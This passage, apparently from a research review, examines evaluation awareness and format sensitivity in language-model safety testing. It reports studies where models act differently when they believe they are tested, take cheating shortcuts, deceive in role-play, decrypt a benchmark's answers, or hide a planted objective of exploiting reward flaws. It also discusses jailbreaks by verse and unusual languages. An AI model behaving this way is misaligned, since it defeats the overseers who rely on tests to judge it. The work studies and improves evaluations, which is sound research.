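Another way to separate format from context is to keep the task the same and change only the line that describes the situation. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, they told the model in one prompt that it was talking to a real user and in the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The probe is the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two prompts. In all six open models they tested, the probe separated real chats from benchmark prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

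The probe cannot have learned layout from its training pairs, but layout is still a confound in the test, because the real chats and the benchmark prompts differ in format. The probe also worked to some extent in base models. Their training text is varied enough that we would expect them to represent the difference between a chat and a benchmark question, whether or not they have any concept of being tested.

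The wording of the announcement matters too. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six announcements of a test and six descriptions of real use, combined them into 36 pairs, and wrapped the same task text in each. Noël built a probe from each pair for four sizes of Qwen2.5. The table pairs one test announcement, about an oversight team watching the session, with three descriptions of real use. Each score is how far the AUROC is from 0.5 at the best layer.

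| Description of real use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model serving requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who used the first description would report that larger models are more aware of tests, and one who used the third would report the opposite. Two published studies disagree about this, and both results lie within the range Noël obtained. With only four models, a correlation can easily arise by chance, but when he split the test questions in half, the trend for each wording was much the same in both halves.

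Noël attributes 0.8% of the variance in the scores to the model. Much more of it comes from models ranking differently under different wordings. Adding test questions therefore barely improves reliability. On a scale from 0 to 1, an unlimited number of questions would raise it from 0.018 to 0.021, while an unlimited number of wordings would raise it to 0.541. Brennan described the same problem for an exam with a single question, which corresponds here to a single announcement.

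These figures come from small models of one family. In two other families, the trend with size also changed direction depending on the wording, but the reliability of a single wording ranged from 0.012 to 0.263 across the three families. The descriptions of real use also differ in the activity they describe, such as working through a job as an agent or chatting privately, so a probe could respond to the activity as well as the wording. Either way, a score from one pair cannot rank models by their awareness of tests in general.

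Noël also examined the questions used to score many of these probes, which come from a set of 400 test-like and real prompts. A simple classifier that only counted words separated the test-like prompts from the real ones with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "would" pointed to tests, and "write" and "message" to real use. Nayan and colleagues rewrote prompts from the same set and, in one of their stronger results, found that probes still separated the two groups with an AUROC of at least 0.98, even when the models' own answers became much less accurate. They infer that the internal signal does not depend on format, but Noël's finding suggests that it could depend on subject matter or vocabulary that survived the rewriting.

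### Tests rewritten as requests for advice

The studies so far examine whether a model can distinguish tests from real use. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) examined whether making a test look more like real use changes what the model does. They started with 371 role-play prompts in which a character has a reason to lie. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote seven versions of each in the style of a real user's message, and the researchers used an existing probe for evaluation awareness to pick the version that looked most like real use. Six models then answered both the original and the chosen version, and model judges labelled each answer as honest, deceptive or a refusal.

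| | Deceptive, original | Deceptive, rewritten | Refusal, original | Refusal, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 55% | 0% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 55% | 3% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 26% | 38% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 40% | 22% | 41% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92% | 70% | 2% | 17% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78% | 76% | 8% | 10% |

On average, deception fell by 25 percentage points, and refusals and honest answers each rose by about 13. Xiong and colleagues write in the abstract that deception fell most in Claude Opus 4.1, but it fell 10 points more in Llama. They also warn that benchmarks make models look more trustworthy than they are, although here the models behaved better on the prompts that resembled real use.

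Xiong and colleagues' explanation is that the models were less inclined to treat the rewritten prompts as tests. The models could also have been responding to the new text itself, and the paper's examples make this likely. In one original prompt, the model plays an employee who has missed a deadline and wants to avoid blame, and a manager asks what happened. In the rewritten version, a user describes being in that situation and asks what to tell the manager. A model might lie in the original because it is playing a part, and recommend honesty in the rewrite because that is often good advice. Meguimtsop and Acuna created a similar problem when they rewrote a misconduct request as a question about whether the conduct was acceptable.

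The labels also fit the two versions differently. The judges compared each answer with an honest and a deceptive reply written for the original scene. Under their instructions, they counted an answer as a refusal if it discussed honesty or deception instead of attempting a reply. An answer in which an adviser explains why lying to a manager would be unwise could meet that definition, which may explain some of the extra refusals. Two people agreed closely with the judges on a sample of 500 answers, but this shows only that the judges applied the labels consistently.

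In the paper, prompts whose probe scores rose more also tended to show larger shifts away from deception, as we would expect if lower test awareness caused the change. But rewrites that raised the score more probably also changed the text more, which could itself explain the larger shifts. The share of prompts that the probe classified as tests also fell only from 85% to 74%, while deception fell by 25 points.

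Evidence from models' written reasoning also fits the awareness explanation poorly. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that spontaneously mention a test refuse more often. If recognising a test made models refuse, prompts that look less like tests should lead to fewer refusals, not more. But the link may not be causal. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) finds the same association but warns that runs in which a model mentions a test may also differ from other runs in other ways. For example, an obviously dangerous request might lead a model both to mention a test and to refuse.

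As a control, Xiong and colleagues altered sentences at random, but they report only that this left the probe scores unchanged, not how the models behaved. A more useful control would compare the most and least test-like of the seven rewrites of each prompt. All seven should be first-person requests for advice, so the model's role would stay the same. If deception fell equally with both, the change of role would be the likely cause. If it fell mainly with the versions that looked most like real use, that would support the awareness explanation, although the probe might still be responding to differences in style.

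### Changing only what the model is told

A stricter control leaves the task unchanged and adds one line about the situation. Nayan and colleagues did this with 200 harmful requests and 35 models. The models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 12.2% when told that the situation was real, and 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the answer. If compliance depended on whether the models believed they were being tested, the two lines should have moved it in opposite directions. Perhaps any line that makes the situation sound serious lowers compliance. Adding an equally serious line that mentions neither testing nor reality, such as a note that the answer will be kept on file, would help to check this.

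*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports a related experiment at OpenAI on how agents respond to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six models did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed success rates substantially, in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect.

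Telling a model that it is being tested may therefore matter less than what the model thinks the test is for. But a stated objective also works as an instruction. A student who learns that an essay will be marked for spelling checks the spelling. The student would do the same if the teacher asked for correct spelling. The experiment shows that models respond to a stated goal, but not how often they guess the goal correctly when they aren't told it.

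Some newer models may react more strongly. In an informal experiment, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) took a task that tempts agents to cheat and added a line saying that it was part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour". The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1 it fell only from 57% to 53%. The task text stayed the same, so a change of genre or layout cannot explain the result. However, the models may have reacted to the hint about what the benchmark measured, and not only to being told that it was a benchmark. A version saying that the benchmark measured running speed would separate the two effects. peralice calls the findings very tentative, and the comparison covers only one task.

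### Several abilities under one name

Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of evaluation awareness across up to 37 open models. The measures included how well models recognised test transcripts, how well they did on Devbunova's four groups, how well a probe separated tests from real use, and how much the framing of a harmful request changed their behaviour. If all six reflected one ability, models that scored high on one should have scored high on the others, but only one of the 15 pairwise correlations was significant. Recognising test transcripts correlated at −0.18 with the score on Devbunova's groups and at −0.11 with the probe's performance.

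Models that were better at recognising test transcripts changed their behaviour less when the framing of harmful requests changed. This was the only strong correlation (−0.79), and it held after controlling for model size. It goes against the simple expectation that models better at detecting tests will adjust to them more.

The other correlations are weaker evidence that the abilities are separate. With about 35 models, a correlation smaller than roughly 0.34 is not significant, and noisy measures correlate weakly even if they reflect the same thing. Thirteen of the 37 models did no better than chance at recognising transcripts, so much of the variation among them may be noise. But Heidari and colleagues found a similar mismatch within models. The models gave no sign of recognising a test in at least 93.9% of replies to benchmark prompts, and the probe's score only weakly predicted which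 replies would show such a sign. Yet when the researchers strengthened the "evaluator" side of the probe's direction in the model's activity, several models mentioned testing more often, so the internal signal can apparently affect what a model writes, even if it usually does not.

Recent commercial models recognise tests fairly well when asked directly. Li and colleagues showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use, and the AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. Format still affects these scores, since the tests were mostly short questions and answers, while the real transcripts included many coding sessions. One of the questions the researchers could ask the models was about "spontaneous phrasing, informal tone, or reactive follow-ups", which is close to asking about register. Which model had written the assistant's replies in the real conversations also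 accounted for 11% of the variation in the verdicts, mainly because of writing style.

Models can clearly recognise more than a test's layout. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model identified the benchmark it was working on, a test of finding obscure facts online, and decrypted the benchmark's answers. Decrypting them took more than a general sense that the question looked like a test.

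A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, so recognition alone does not make a test misleading. The commentator cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, uses "evaluation invariance" for the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is in a test. Even a model that recognises no tests could give unrepresentative answers because it responds to their layout. According to cheema, Anthropic reported that awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. Anthropic said little about whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

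## Whether the shifts reveal a disposition

A model's answers may change with the format of a test even if the model doesn't recognise it as a test or guess who is watching. It is harder to say what the change shows about the model. Qwen3-max, for example, was far less safe in verse than in prose. The artifact reading is that the rewriting interfered with the measurement. The concealment reading is that verse exposed what the trained answers hide. The context-dependent reading is that neither response is more real than the other.

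### When nothing hidden has come out

A shift is most plausibly a measurement artifact when the rewrite changes what the user is asking for. For example, researchers turned requests for scientific misconduct into questions about whether it was acceptable. The refusal rate rose, but the models may have been just as willing to help with the misconduct.

Another explanation is that the change in behaviour is real but doesn't reveal a hidden disposition. Developers teach refusal with examples, and the model may not refuse when the text looks different from those examples. Klerings and colleagues deliberately used only imperative requests in safety training, and the resulting model was likely to answer conditional ones. More varied examples closed most of the gap. The narrow set of examples explains this result much better than a hidden willingness to answer conditional requests.

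The essay *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* takes failures of this kind as evidence that a trained system has ended up with goals other than those its developers aimed for, which is called inner misalignment. It argues against the optimistic view that current models already reason well about morality, so aligning more capable ones should be fairly easy. The argument has some force, because a model that cared about preventing harm would presumably still care when a request was written in verse. But such a model might not recognize the harm in an unfamiliar kind of text, as a kind person might miss the cruelty of a joke in a language they half understand. The failure shows that the training was narrower than intended, but it doesn't show which goals, if any, the model has instead.

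Even cautious replies may be partly a matter of style. Farzulla (2026), in *Genre Mimicry vs. Ethical Reasoning in Abliterated Language Models*, points out that warnings are common in financial writing but not in crime fiction, so a model that imitates its sources will reproduce the difference. He tested nine models, seven of which no longer had their usual refusal mechanism. They warned or refused in 78% of replies about fraud and 30% of replies about violence, but a safety classifier still judged 98 of the 118 replies containing warnings or refusals unsafe. This is weak evidence about genre, because the requests also differed in subject and two of the nine models showed the opposite pattern. Asking for the same information in both genres would be a fairer test.

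### Values and surface features that vary together

Training can fail to generalize when a value and a surface feature occur together in every example. If all the harmful requests in the training data are blunt prose, "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse harmful requests in blunt prose" fit the data equally well.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models explain a user's choices by values or by style. The researchers showed each model a series of choices that an imaginary user had made between two AI assistants. For example, the user might always prefer an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally to one that is fair and writes informally. The researchers then swapped the styles and asked the model whether the user would choose the harm-avoiding assistant that writes informally or the fair one that writes formally. A model scores 1 if its predictions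 always follow the value, 0 if they always follow the style, and about 0.5 if it guesses.

Nine models from 2024 and 2025 averaged 0.30, so they followed the surface feature 70% of the time. Increasing the number of examples from the minimum to 40 barely changed the average, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Telling the models to follow the deeper value raised the average only to 0.33, while step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 0.25. The value itself made more difference, with models scoring 0.51 when the user's choices expressed tradition and 0.42 when they expressed universalism.

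A low score doesn't necessarily reflect a mistake. Someone who picks the formal assistant 40 times may simply like formality, and nothing in the examples rules this out. People did much better in one validation study, predicting the value-aligned choice 91% of the time, but the researchers had told them which value the user preferred. The models were also accurate when given that information. They had trouble working out the value from the choices, which the study did not ask people to do.

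The benchmark measures what a model infers about a user, not what the model values, and its examples appear in the prompt without changing the model. But if models favour surface features this readily, it is more plausible that refusal training teaches them to respond partly to the form of a request. Models can also learn the underlying value from training. The model that Baines and colleagues taught a fair-minded charter usually put the charter above profit, even though the decisions it practised on had not distinguished the two.

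### What lies beneath the trained answers

On the concealment reading, the habits a model learns in post-training may not apply to every kind of prompt. The small assistant in Šekrst's study fits this reading, because it answered much like its base model without its chat template. A poem or a diary might similarly bypass the trained answers.

But base models also refuse some harmful requests. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) sent 100 harmful instructions to three small base models and found that they refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for the corresponding chat models. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests. In two of the three pairs, the base and chat models relied on the same internal direction to refuse. Removing it from the base models almost eliminated their refusals, so post-training had mostly strengthened a tendency to refuse that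 the base models already had.

Some of those refusals may have come from chatbot conversations in the training data. Readers of the post pointed out that the developers of two of the models had probably filtered that data or added artificial instructions. The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained almost entirely on text from before ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the requests, and its refusals were blunter than those of its chat version.

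It is also unclear what disposition verse reveals. A model that explains how to commit a crime in response to a poem is following a request, and its tendency to do that is already evident in millions of ordinary conversations. The difference is that the model did not refuse, which can be explained without a disposition to cause harm.

The concealment reading also predicts that very different formats will expose the same tendency. If these models have a concealed tendency, unusual formats do not expose it consistently. Claude Haiku 4.5 became safer in verse but gave many more unsafe replies in other literary and scholarly formats, while Llama 3.3 70B became safer in both formal and casual Bengali.

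### Finks, masks and mimics

Philosophers have described several ways a disposition can exist without showing. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis (1997) imagines a sorcerer who watches over a fragile glass and, if anything strikes it, instantly casts a spell that makes it tough. Lewis calls a disposition finkish if it would vanish as soon as anyone tested it. A mask, or antidote, leaves the disposition in place but blocks its effect, as packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking when struck.

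*Antidotes all the way down?* (Bird 2004) illustrates the difference between finkish and masked dispositions with an irascible man who thinks anger is a sin. If he takes a fast-acting drug that makes him placid whenever someone provokes him, his irascibility is finkish. If he bites his tongue, he is still irascible but has masked it. A mimic is a third kind of case, in which the behaviour appears without the disposition.

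| | Philosophers' example | Possible counterpart in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Fink | A spell toughens a fragile glass as something strikes it | A model loses its tendency to take shortcuts when it recognises a test |
| Mask | Packing protects a fragile glass | A provider's filter blocks a harmful reply that the model has written |
| Mimic | An iron pot breaks when struck because someone has attached a grenade to it | A model with no tendency to threaten people writes a threat for a character in a story |

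A fink removes a tendency, as when a drug takes away someone's irascibility, whereas a mask hides the tendency but leaves its cause in place. Researchers found something like a mask in low-resource languages, where probes could usually separate harmful from harmless requests even though the models rarely refused. The unfamiliar language hid a desirable tendency, refusal, so an unusual format can hide a tendency as well as expose one.

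A test can create the disposition it is meant to detect. *Minkish dispositions* quotes C. B. Martin's original example, in which a machine makes a dead wire live for as long as a conductor touches it. Anyone who touches the wire to check it will conclude that it was live all along. Prompts may work the same way. In one experiment, most models reported an experience after being instructed to "focus on any focus itself". Even if the reports were accurate, the instruction may have produced the state they describe.

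The sorcerer and the packing protect a fragile glass from outside, but post-training changes the model itself. Handfield and Bird (2007), in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, argue that if the interfering factor is part of the object and fairly permanent, the object does not have the disposition. For example, a reactor made of uranium, boron rods and a reliable fail-safe is not disposed to melt down, even though a pile of uranium may be. By this argument, a model that reliably refuses harmful requests in prose has no hidden disposition to grant them in prose. The base model may have had that disposition, but it is a different object. If the finished model grants the requests in verse, it has a further disposition that tests in prose missed.

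For this argument, we also have to say whether we mean the model or the product. A provider's filter is outside the model but part of the product, so it can mask a harmful tendency that the model has and the product lacks.

Lewis, by contrast, allowed that a glass with a built-in fink could be both disposed to break and disposed not to break. Handfield and Bird reply that someone must then explain which disposition counts, which they call the privileging problem. Their example is a man who understands addition but sometimes forgets to carry. He may have a disposition to add correctly that his poor memory disturbs, or a disposition to follow an odd rule that gives exactly his wrong answers. Pointing to a part of his brain that adds correctly doesn't help, because we would still need a reason to choose that part. Anyone who says that the base model, or the model in verse, is the real one has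 the same problem.

Manley and Wasserman avoid choosing a single condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that an object is disposed to do M in condition C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the possible cases of C. This suits language models, whose behaviour is measured in percentages, but someone has to decide how much each kind of case counts. For instance, whether grok-4 is safer than qwen3-max depends on what proportion of harmful requests are in verse, which can't be determined by testing the models alone.

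### Stable characters that vary

Psychologists had a similar dispute about people. For decades they tested whether people who ranked high on a trait such as friendliness or conscientiousness in one situation also ranked high in others, and they usually found only weak correlations. Some averaged behaviour over many situations and treated the remaining variation as error. In *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, Mischel and Shoda (1995) argue that this variation can itself be part of a person's character. They compare averages to a climate record, which shows that San Francisco is generally cooler than Los Angeles but doesn't explain the changes in the weather.

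Their main evidence comes from a six-week summer camp, where observers watched children aged 7 to 13 for an average of 167 hours each. They recorded how each child behaved in five situations, for example when a peer teased the child or an adult gave praise. The researchers then compared each child with the others in the same situation:

z = (child's rate − average rate in that situation) / standard deviation in that situation

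This removes the effect a situation has on everyone. If personality were only a general level of aggression, the pattern that remained for each child would be noise and would not recur. One child was far more verbally aggressive than the others after a warning from an adult, but less aggressive than average when a peer was friendly. This child's pattern correlated at 0.89 across two separate sets of observations, and another child's at 0.49.

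These two children are illustrations, and with only five situations a correlation of 0.49 could easily be chance. The argument depends on stable patterns across the whole group, which Mischel and Shoda say the camp data show. They describe such a pattern as a set of if-then relations, such as a child lashing out if an adult warns her but not if a friend approaches.

The same calculation makes sense for models. The table shows the results for two models from the prose and verse experiment, not divided by the standard deviation.

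| Unsafe-response rate compared with the average of 25 models | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| grok-4 | 8 points above | 9 points below |
| qwen3-max | 5 points below | 12 points above |

Subtracting the average removes the level shift and leaves the differences in how the models respond to verse. With 1,200 requests per format, these differences are too large to be chance, so they would probably recur with new requests rewritten in the same way, but they may not recur with poems by someone else.

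Mischel and Shoda also warn against defining situations by their everyday labels. Earlier researchers had compared places such as dining halls and playgrounds, but children describing one another distinguished encounters by whether they were pleasant and whether the other person was an adult. "Verse" and "news report" may be similarly superficial labels. Formal Bengali prompts, for instance, came with a reporter's purpose, which may have mattered more than the style. A useful profile of a model would name the situational features that drive its behaviour, so that researchers could predict how it would behave in untested formats.

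Large variation does not show that a model lacks a character. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* cites estimates that only 18–33% of the variation in people's momentary personality states is between people, and the rest is within each person. We do not conclude that people have no personalities, and the large effect of instructed personas in *EigenBench* is no better evidence that models lack character.

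### One model, many characters

A child at camp is plainly the same person when a friend approaches and when an adult issues a warning. *Role play with large language models* (Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, 2023) questions whether a chatbot's statements come from a single speaker in that sense, and suggests treating them as the statements of a character that the model plays. It compares the model to someone who answers in a game of twenty questions without ever choosing an object, and only keeps each answer consistent with the earlier ones. At the end, this player can name an object that fits, but might have named another.

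On this account, the assistant is one character, and writing a diary, a Reddit post or a vlog script brings out others. A comment on the essay about jailbreaks and inner misalignment similarly objects that the essay assumes a single agent when a language model simulates many. According to the comment, many jailbreaks work by replacing the helpful character with a different one.

Base models provide some evidence for this view. In a comment on their post, Kissane and colleagues report that the base model Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant". When they added a sentence introducing a helpful and polite AI assistant, the model refused all of them, although many refusals were claims that it did not understand or could not help. Another commenter wrote that a base model would probably predict that a "henchman" would have fewer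 scruples than an "assistant". The bees and crows in *Story Imprinting* also support this view, because one trained model had different habits depending on which character it resembled.

The role-play account can explain almost any result after the fact. Its proponents can say that verse led the model to play a careful character if the model is safer in verse, or a reckless character if it is less safe. To test the account, researchers have to specify in advance which character a format will elicit and how that character will behave.

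Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, looked inside small open models to compare values they express unprompted with values they express on instruction. They collected replies to 26,334 real queries, once with no system prompt and once with a system prompt such as "You value Stimulation". Another model sorted the replies by whether they expressed the value, and the researchers calculated a direction in the model's internal activity for each condition:

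value direction = average activity when the reply expresses the value − average activity when it does not

The two directions for the same value partly overlapped, and adding either one to the model's activity changed how strongly the model expressed that value. The part found only in unprompted replies made the wording more varied, while the part found only in prompted replies made the model follow instructions more closely, even in unrelated tasks such as translation.

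The processes of acting on an instructed value and expressing a value unprompted therefore partly overlap. Some of the overlap could come from shared vocabulary, since replies about tradition use similar words in both conditions. The model also still plays a character when the system prompt is empty, because it answers as the assistant.

### Telling the readings apart

If a format exposes a real tendency, behaviour in that format should predict behaviour elsewhere. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 passed a test of this kind when they read more letters on the topics they had said they liked. Models' answers to a values questionnaire predicted their choices in scenarios less well. For the concealment reading to hold, the unusual format should also predict better than the usual one. If unsafe replies in verse predicted which models later misbehave as agents, and unsafe replies in prose did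 not, verse would have exposed a general tendency. If unsafe replies in verse predicted only replies to other poems, the context-dependent reading would fit better.

The shift should also persist when the meaning stays the same. Preferences between countries partly meet this condition, because they changed much more with the writing task than with paraphrasing, although the vlog script may also have changed who "you" refers to. Nobody has reported a comparable check for the poems.

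The most direct test is to plant a tendency in a model and see which formats reveal it, since the researchers then know the right answer. In the 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the automatic scoring that developers use in training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. The fourth team could only converse with the model, while the others could also examine its internal activity and training data.

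A later experiment in the same paper is closer to the question of format. When the model wrote the user's side of a conversation, it disclosed information about the flaws that it did not disclose as the assistant. Changing the speaker thus revealed knowledge that the researchers had given the model, but a model can know about a flaw without being disposed to exploit it.

*AuditBench* (2026) extends the approach to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it does not admit to when asked. An automated investigator did best with tools that sent the model many different prompts. These prompts varied in content as well as format, so the result does not show how much changing the genre alone would help. The investigator also found behaviours more easily when the researchers had planted them with documents than with example conversations, so a method that recovers one planted behaviour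 may miss another.

Two of the training experiments on stories and documents can also serve as audits. Questions about their charter would not have distinguished the two models that Baines and colleagues trained, but giving the models decisions to make did. A test with only polite users would have missed all of the sabotage in *Story Imprinting*.

Audits also need models with nothing planted in them, for comparison. Suppose researchers give ten copies of a model a hidden dislike of spreadsheets, leave ten others alone, and ask all 20 for a short story about an office. If eight of the first ten write a character who hates spreadsheets, but so do seven of the other ten, the character mainly reflects what office stories are like and is little evidence of the hidden dislike.

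### Refusals, values and self-descriptions

Whether the shifts reveal an underlying disposition matters least for refusals. A dangerous explanation can do the same damage whether the user asked for it in prose or in verse, so evaluators worry about the unsafe reply itself. The evidence fits training that covers some formats better than others, with gaps that differ between models. Those gaps need closing whether or not the model has an underlying disposition to refuse.

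Stated values are different because people use them to predict other behavior, such as how a model will advise a user or act on its own. Whether they reveal a disposition may depend on how fine a distinction the evaluator draws. The broad order of outcomes was similar in every writing task, which a lasting preference explains better than a series of unrelated characters. The exchange rates between outcomes varied much more, as did some models' rankings of lives in different regions. On these finer comparisons, the model may have no single preference, or it may be predicting what a vlogger would choose.

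Even if a model described itself the same way in a chat, a diary and a story, this would be weak evidence that the description is accurate, because it could be a convention of all three genres. Changing the format can discredit a self-description by showing that it follows the genre, but supporting one requires evidence that the state it describes helped to produce the words, as Šekrst's causation condition requires.

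## How to control for format in an evaluation

Evaluators can avoid most of the confounds in these experiments by planning for format before they collect replies. Official guidance covers only part of this planning. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from a network of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to define in advance exactly what they want to measure and to check automatic grading against human judgements. But it doesn't cover refusal tests or tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.

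*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a study of harmful requests, comes closer to a full procedure. It tested five models on 370 requests in five versions: the English original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, English mixed with Chinese phrases, and an indirect question.

### Name the claim, then choose the formats

"This model rarely helps with fraud" could be a claim about 300 particular requests, about the requests that customers actually send, or about any request that a determined fraudster might write. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 publication from the US standards agency, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all similar questions. The wider claim has a larger margin of error, because a different set of questions could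 have given a different score. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the fixed set but not on questions of that kind in general. Likewise, a claim about formats in general has a larger margin of error than a claim about only the formats tested.

To support a claim about ordinary use, evaluators can sort a sample of real messages by format and test the common ones. If the claim is about misuse, they should add formats that have weakened refusals before, such as verse or a request for a news report, even if customers never use them. A plain question also counts as a format, since it has its own register. Each format needs several texts by more than one writer, because a score for "verse" may otherwise only show how models respond to one writer's poems.

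### Write matched versions and check them

Evaluators should write every version of each request before the test and send the same texts to all the models. If each model rewrites its own requests, its skill at rewriting affects its score. Models may also refuse to rewrite harmful requests, or make them milder. Zhou and colleagues therefore used translation software and a rule-based program for three of their four rewrites, and a language model only for the indirect questions. According to their judge, 82% of the indirect questions kept the original intent, compared with 92–94% of the other rewrites. Some of the indirect questions had become abstract, which made the models look safer in that format than they were.

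A rewrite can change the meaning, the intent or the speech act. The table shows an example of each for the request "Write a text message that pretends to come from a bank."

| Rewritten request | What changed |
|---|---|
| hey can u write me a text that pretends to be from a bank | Only the register |
| Write a text message that mentions a bank. | Meaning: the pretence has gone |
| I train bank staff to spot fraud. Write a text message that pretends to come from a bank. | Intent: the user has a legitimate purpose |
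| Is it wrong to write a text message that pretends to come from a bank? | Speech act: a verdict is a complete answer |

The best people to check this are readers who have not seen the original. They can note what the user wants, why, and what a complete answer would contain, and the evaluators can compare these notes across versions. Models are less dependable checkers. *BLiMP* tests grammar with paired sentences, and *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) reports that a panel of models flagged 1.7% of the BLiMP pairs as faulty when 5.5% were. No model checker in that study was worth more than one human judge. Intent is unlikely to be easier to check than grammar.

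A single faulty version of a prompt can make wording seem to affect scores far more than it otherwise would. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gave models a multiple-choice test with several versions of the instructions. One version left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many replies ran on until the program cut them off. Without that version, the wording of the instructions accounted for 2.7% of the error variance in the scores. Including it and marking the unfinished replies as wrong would have raised the share to 70%.

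Length and vocabulary usually change with genre, so evaluators should compare each poem with a prose version of the same length that uses similar words.

Each harmful request also needs a harmless counterpart on the same topic in every format. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote 250 harmless prompts in the same ways, each model answered the original but refused at least one rewrite for 6–18% of the prompts. For 5–13% of harmful prompts, each model replied safely to the original but unsafely to at least one rewrite. Rewriting therefore seems to make models less predictable on both harmless and harmful requests, although the two sets of prompts covered different topics.

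### Cross the models with the formats, and repeat

Every model should receive every version, through the same kind of access and with the same settings. If one model gets only prose and another only verse, any difference in their results could come from the models, the formats, or both.

Sending the same request several times shows how often the reply changes by chance. Zhou and colleagues sent the original requests to two models five times each with randomness turned off. DeepSeek-V3's wording differed in 98% of the repeats, but for none of the 370 requests did either model's reply go from safe to unsafe. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the changes between versions for those two models. The researchers did not run this check on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest changes.

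### Validate the judges in each format

A judge with different error rates in two formats can create a difference that does not exist. In the experiment by Eiras and colleagues, the HarmBench judge caught 88% of harmful replies in their original form and wrongly flagged 22% of harmless ones. For the same replies retold as stories, the figures were 64% and 14%. Suppose a model's true unsafe-response rate is 20% in both formats. The measured rates would then be

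original form: 0.88 × 0.20 + 0.22 × 0.80 = 35.2%

stories: 0.64 × 0.20 + 0.14 × 0.80 = 24.0%

The model would look 11 points safer in stories although nothing about its behaviour had changed. If evaluators know both error rates for a format, they can work backwards:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (h − f)

As before, h is the share of harmful replies that the judge catches and f is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. For the stories, this gives (0.24 − 0.14) / (0.64 − 0.14) = 0.20. To estimate h and f, people have to label a sample of replies in each format. Each sample has to be fairly large, because an estimate of 64% from 50 harmful replies has a margin of error of about 13 points.

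Evaluators should count misses and false alarms separately. Three of the four judges in *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how well models respect human rights, missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, and the fourth did the reverse. One of the four, Fanar, also had a safety filter that often blocked it from judging the bad replies. If this happens more in one format than in another, the missing labels will bias the comparison. Checking the total number of flags is not enough either, since a classifier can flag a plausible number of replies and still pick the wrong ones, as Llama Guard 4 seems to have done in the Bengali study.

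Using several models as judges helps, but they can share mistakes, so they don't replace human labels. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, differences between three judges accounted for 44% of the error variance in the estimated safety rate, while the wording of their instructions accounted for less than 0.5%. In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026), 16 models rated transcripts of mathematics lessons and agreed with one another more than with expert human raters.

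Those labels should cover every format, because consistency can vary with genre too. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) compared two human raters with seven models on stories and emails by learners of Chinese. The human raters were more reliable overall, but the gap was smaller on the stories.

### Generalizability theory

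Once the scores are in, evaluators need to know how far they would carry over to other formats. Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed generalizability theory in the 1960s to answer this kind of question about exams. It splits the variance in a set of scores by source. For models tested in several formats, each score is a sum:

score = overall average + model + format + model × format + residual

The model term is how far a model's average over all formats lies above or below those of the other models. The format term is a level shift. The model × format term is how much a format's effect on a particular model differs from its average effect across models, and it can produce rank shifts. The residual is chance variation, such as from the evaluators' choice of requests. The variances of these four terms are σ²m, σ²f, σ²mf and σ²e.

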